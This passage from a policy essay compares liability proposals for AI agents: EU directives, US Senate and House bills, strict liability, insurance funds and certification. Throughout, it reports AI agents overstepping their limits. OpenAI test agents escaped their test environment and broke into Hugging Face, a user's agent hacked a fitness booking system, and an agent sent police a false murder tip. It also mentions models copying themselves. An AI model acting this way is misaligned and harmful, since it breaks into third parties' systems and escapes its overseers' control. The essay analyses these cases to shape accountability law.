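On 22 October 2026 the parties that support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen split over whether to bring the rules back. As Stanciuc reports, Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal a big mistake and urged the Commission to revive the directive. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI. She compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone expects the manufacturer to pay. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member who had led Parliament's work on the AI omnibus, replied that Europe already has a full rulebook in the AI Act, parts of which are not yet in force.

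The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had taken a similar position at a Dublin summit that month, according to Jahangir. But the centre-right is divided. Axel Voss, a German member who led Parliament's work on the withdrawn directive, has criticised the Commission's enforcement of the AI Act and is among those who see gaps in the law.

Kokalari has a reasonable point about timing, because nobody can yet tell how much harm the AI Act will prevent, though the omnibus is one reason for the delay. But the Act mainly aims to prevent harm. Its fines go to public budgets, and if an AI agent breaks into a company's servers, the Act gives the company no right to compensation. The Act could therefore be sufficient as safety law and still leave victims to cover their own losses.

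The other side's phone charger example is weak because, from 9 December 2026, the Product Liability Directive treats AI software much as it treats a charger, so a person injured by either can claim. Van Sparrentak's proposal on testing addresses a gap, because product liability depends on a product having reached the market or entered service. Other areas of law have no such condition. If a company tests a rocket engine and debris lands on a house, its liability does not depend on whether the engine was on sale. An EU act on testing could also cover tests run in California that caused damage in the EU, though collecting compensation from a company with no assets in Europe would be harder.

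OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also suggested a framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, according to Stanciuc. Coverage would depend on what a company's model can do, so a company could be covered before selling anything.

### The American proposals

In the United States, the states make most liability law, and Congress has been considering whether to add to it or override it. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and displace state AI laws. Under the version reported in Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps. Developers would owe that duty to the government,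 so it would help a victim only if courts could use a breach as evidence of negligence.

Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, chose a different standard, recklessness. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that his bill would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, and would confirm that criminal hacking laws apply to both. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that he introduced it with Chris Murphy, a Democrat. At a hearing on 30 September, the law professor Paul Ohm said the criminal part may need new wording because some hacking offences require intent, a test that legislators wrote for human offenders. Ohm also thought that existing state law could already support many claims, and he urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers. Most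 of Hawley's Republican colleagues on the panel were more worried about falling behind China. The day before the hearing, AI executives had signed a commitment at the White House that President Trump called "morally binding".

In the House, Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft "CLAIM Act" on 7 October that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents harm them (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). On the same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee presented a framework for catastrophic AI risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

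The courts may act sooner. On 29 September the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in under California's computer-access law. It is not seeking damages, but an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. A judgment might settle whether a company "accesses" a computer when its agent does so without being asked, which would matter to later claimants seeking damages. Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*).

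### Strict liability without a defect

Product liability is only partly strict, because the claimant must still prove a defect. Several proposals for AI would remove that requirement, so the claimant would have to prove only that the system caused her harm.

Proposals differ on who should pay. Andrea Bertolini, in a 2025 study for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee, argued for making a single operator strictly liable for a high-risk system, so that a victim has one clear defendant and need not work out which of several companies caused the failure. An online essay, *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, would hold whoever deploys the model liable, much as the law often holds owners liable for what their farm animals do. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill, instead makes the developers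 of the most powerful models liable and exempts the businesses and people who use them. It also voids contracts that shift the cost back to customers.

In an Australian case described in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), a user wanted a place in a full fitness class, and his AI agent allegedly broke into the booking software and removed another customer to make room. If whoever deploys the model is liable, the user pays. But unlike a farmer, who can fence in his animals, this user probably had no way of knowing that his agent would hack anything or of training it not to. The supplier had far more control, and product liability law uses control to decide who is liable for changes after sale.

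In the Hugging Face break-in the choice would have made no difference, because OpenAI both developed and ran the agents. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, applies to advanced AI the American doctrine on activities such as blasting, which stay dangerous however careful people are. Under this doctrine OpenAI would owe compensation however good its test environment was. He concedes that courts have traditionally reserved the doctrine for activities that threaten physical harm, so Hugging Face would need them to extend it to data theft and financial loss. The model bill probably would not cover the break-in either, because it applies only to harm on the scale of 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

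The economic case for strict liability goes back to a 1980 argument by the economist Steven Shavell. Suppose that each hacking test a company runs, however carefully, has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a break-in that costs outsiders €2 million, making the expected harm €2,000 per test. A careful company pays none of this under a negligence rule, so it will run any test worth more than the company spends on it. Strict liability makes the company pay for all of the harm, so it will skip tests that are not worth the extra €2,000. Negligence law rarely has this effect, because courts consider how carefully a company ran a test but seldom whether it should have run so many.

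The difficulty is deciding which harms count. If an agent finds a cheaper supplier, the old one loses money, but nobody thinks the developer should compensate it. Product law excludes such claims by requiring a defect. Liability for explosives does not need that requirement, because flying debris is plainly harmful. Machinery law names hazards, such as crushing and noise, in terms that an engineer can measure, and legislators could do the same for a few things that agents do. Unauthorised entry into a computer system is a good candidate, because the owner usually either gave permission or did not. Strict liability for break-ins alone would therefore be workable, and it would cover Hugging Face. It would not extend easily to investment advice, because someone would first have to decide whether bad advice or a bad market caused the loss.

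Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, raises the further objections that strict liability might not work, might curtail open-source development, and might push AI companies into their customers' markets. The last is plausible, since a company that pays for what its customers do with a model has a reason to do the work itself. The worry about open source is more serious. The model bill would make a developer that publishes its model's weights (the numerical settings) liable for foreseeable catastrophic harm for five years, although it cannot recall or correct copies that others hold. Supporters can reply that publication is the developer's last chance to control the model, and so the right time to make it consider the cost of harm. That is convincing for a model that can attack a power grid. The bill's high thresholds would exclude most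 other models, but a broader rule covering ordinary losses could make it too risky to publish even less capable ones.

### Fault liability with easier proof

The withdrawn directive is still the most developed version of this design, but it would have helped Hugging Face little. OpenAI's test models would hardly have counted as high-risk systems under the AI Act, so the disclosure rule would not have applied. The presumption of causation would have been unnecessary, because OpenAI had announced that the agents were its own. Hugging Face would still have had to prove fault and, in a country such as Germany, to show harm beyond purely financial loss.

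A stronger version reverses the burden of proof. Article 2050 of Italy's Civil Code already makes anyone who carries on a dangerous activity liable for the damage unless they prove that they took all suitable measures to avoid it. If a court accepted that testing hacking agents is a dangerous activity, OpenAI would have to justify its precautions. It could point to its isolated test environment, but it had switched off safeguards and, according to a Reuters report that Porcaro cites, did not realise it was responsible until nearly a week after the breach. A court could easily find that suitable measures include monitoring one's own agents.

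Hawley's standard is harder to meet. Recklessness generally means consciously ignoring a serious risk, and OpenAI could argue that a company that builds an isolated environment is not ignoring the risk of escape. The effect of a recklessness standard also depends on the surrounding law. A new claim for recklessness gives victims another option if they can still sue for ordinary negligence. An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would instead use the standard to limit victims' claims, by shielding a developer with a public safety plan from liability for a catastrophe that it did not cause "intentionally or recklessly". Anat Lior, an expert on AI liability, told Fortune (2026) that this is not a common standard for highly dangerous activities.

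Porcaro objects to negligence because judges and juries would have to interpret cutting-edge research to decide what reasonable care requires. Machinery law addresses this problem by writing the duties down in advance. The warehouse robot's manufacturer knows that learning must not alter safety settings, and an injured worker can cite that rule without having to establish what good engineering requires. Legislators could likewise require developers to test hacking agents without an internet connection, or to be able to stop them within a minute. At the Senate hearing, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models, recommended preserving agents' "chain of thought", the text in which a model works through a task. A duty to preserve this text would resemble the requirement to keep machines' decision records for one year, and a missing record could count against the developer, as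 it does under the Product Liability Directive.

Written duties work for machines largely because the manufacturer must define the task and the space in which the machine operates. An agent sold to the public has no defined task or space, and a duty to "take reasonable care whatever the user asks" is hardly more precise than negligence. The Hugging Face agents were an easier case because they had one task, a benchmark, and one boundary, the test environment, which they crossed. Rules for tests may therefore be easier to write than rules for finished products, although the EU has legislated for finished products first.

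### Compulsory insurance or a compensation fund

A right to compensation is worth little if the liable company cannot pay. In a 2017 resolution on robotics, the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider compulsory insurance, with a fund for damage that no policy covers. In 2020, Parliament drafted a regulation that would have made operators of high-risk AI strictly liable and required them to carry insurance. The draft capped compensation at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for damage to property or for significant immaterial harm that leads to a verifiable economic loss. In its 2022 proposal, the Commission left out strict liability and compulsory insurance, promising only to review later whether they were needed.

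Under the 2020 draft, Hugging Face could arguably have recovered up to €1 million if legislators had listed hacking agents as high-risk systems. The insurance would have added little, because OpenAI can pay a claim of that size. Insurance matters more when the operator may be unable to pay, such as a two-person company whose agent has disabled a hospital's booking system.

A fund can also compensate victims when nobody knows whom to sue. EU countries already have bodies that do this for people hit by uninsured or unidentified vehicles. The attacker in the Hugging Face case was likewise unidentified for several days after the company disclosed the attack. *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* (Lopez, 2026) argues that corporate liability does not cover AI agents with no owner, and proposes an AI credit system. Today somebody usually rents the computers an agent runs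 on, so "no owner" will mostly mean that nobody has found the owner. That could change, because Anthropic has reported, according to Kahn, that small models might soon be able to copy themselves. A copy on a stolen account may have no operator. A fund could compensate its victims without anyone having to decide whether a program can owe money.

Insurers will object that they cannot price the risk. They normally rely on past losses and on one customer's accident being independent of another's, but AI agents have little loss history and their accidents are unlikely to be independent.

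Suppose 1,000 companies run agents, and each has a 1% chance per year of causing a €1 million loss. Expected claims are €10 million a year. If the accidents are independent, claims will exceed €21 million in fewer than one year in 1,000, so an insurer with modest reserves can cover them. Now suppose all the companies use the same model, and there is a 1% chance per year that one flaw makes all their agents fail together. Expected claims are still €10 million a year, but on average there are no claims in 99 years out of 100 and €1 billion in the other. An insurer with the same premiums and reserves as before would go bankrupt when that year came.

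The usual reply is to add an industry pool on top of each company's own cover, like the one for German drug companies, and to leave any further losses to a legal cap or the state. This works for large but finite losses, but not for the catastrophes that the Future of Life Institute describes as too large for any insurer to absorb. After such a catastrophe, a strictly liable developer can lose everything it owns and still leave most victims unpaid, so strict liability is useful almost entirely because it makes developers careful beforehand.

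Better incident records would help insurers set prices. Lehane (2026) writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI supports a duty to notify organisations promptly when a developer's models break through their security and reach protected systems. Kahn reports that the White House has ordered frontier companies to disclose known incidents. Early counts will be too low, because companies don't notice every incident when it happens. Anthropic apparently discovered only by going back through old logs that one of its agents had sent a false tip about a murder to the Philadelphia police. Even complete records would quickly become outdated. The Commission can use four years of data on circular saw accidents because saws change little in that time, but four years of data on agents would mostly cover models that nobody uses any more.

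### Certification in return for limited liability

ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) contrasts tort liability (the stick) with immunity for companies that accept measures such as outside audits and disclosure (the carrot). The argument is that companies hide what they know about their systems when they fear lawsuits, and that immunity would let them be open with auditors. Parliament's 2017 resolution included a similar idea, under which companies that paid into a compensation fund could have limited liability.

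California has been building the institutions that such a scheme would need. According to Lehane, the legislature had passed two relevant bills by September 2026. SB 813 sets up a process for designating independent organisations to assess AI risks, which closely resembles the EU's designation of notified bodies, and AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register and be independent. OpenAI supports both bills, and one of its senior executives has endorsed a plan for mandatory outside reviews, as CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports. Supporting audits is not the same as asking for immunity in return, and legislators can require audits without granting immunity.

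Hugging Face's claim would depend on what the auditor had certified. A certificate for a released model would not cover an unreleased prototype with its safeguards switched off, so OpenAI would remain fully liable under ordinary law. If the certificate covered OpenAI's testing arrangements, Hugging Face could lose its claim because the auditor had missed the escape route. SB 3444 would probably not have applied, since the break-in fell well short of a catastrophe.

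EU product law deliberately avoids exchanging immunity for certification, since neither a CE marking nor a certificate prevents an injured worker from claiming compensation. The breast implant cases show the reason for this, because the manufacturer passed repeated audits while using an unauthorised gel. Under an immunity rule, the women could have claimed against it only by proving the deception. Supporters of immunity can respond by excluding fraud and requiring the certified company to carry insurance. A smaller reward would also meet much of the criticism. For example, certification could cap a developer's liability for financial losses but leave it fully liable for injuries, which would give auditors access without leaving victims to bear the loss from every mistake.

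A notified body can measure a robot's stopping distance, and it knows which task the robot will perform. It could not give comparable figures for everything a general-purpose agent might do on the internet. Containment is easier to examine, because an auditor can put a capable model into the test environment and let it try to escape. But the result depends on how capable that model is, so the auditor has to repeat the test if a stronger prototype arrives three months later. A certificate valid for five years, like a machinery approval, would protect the developer long after the evidence behind it was out of date.
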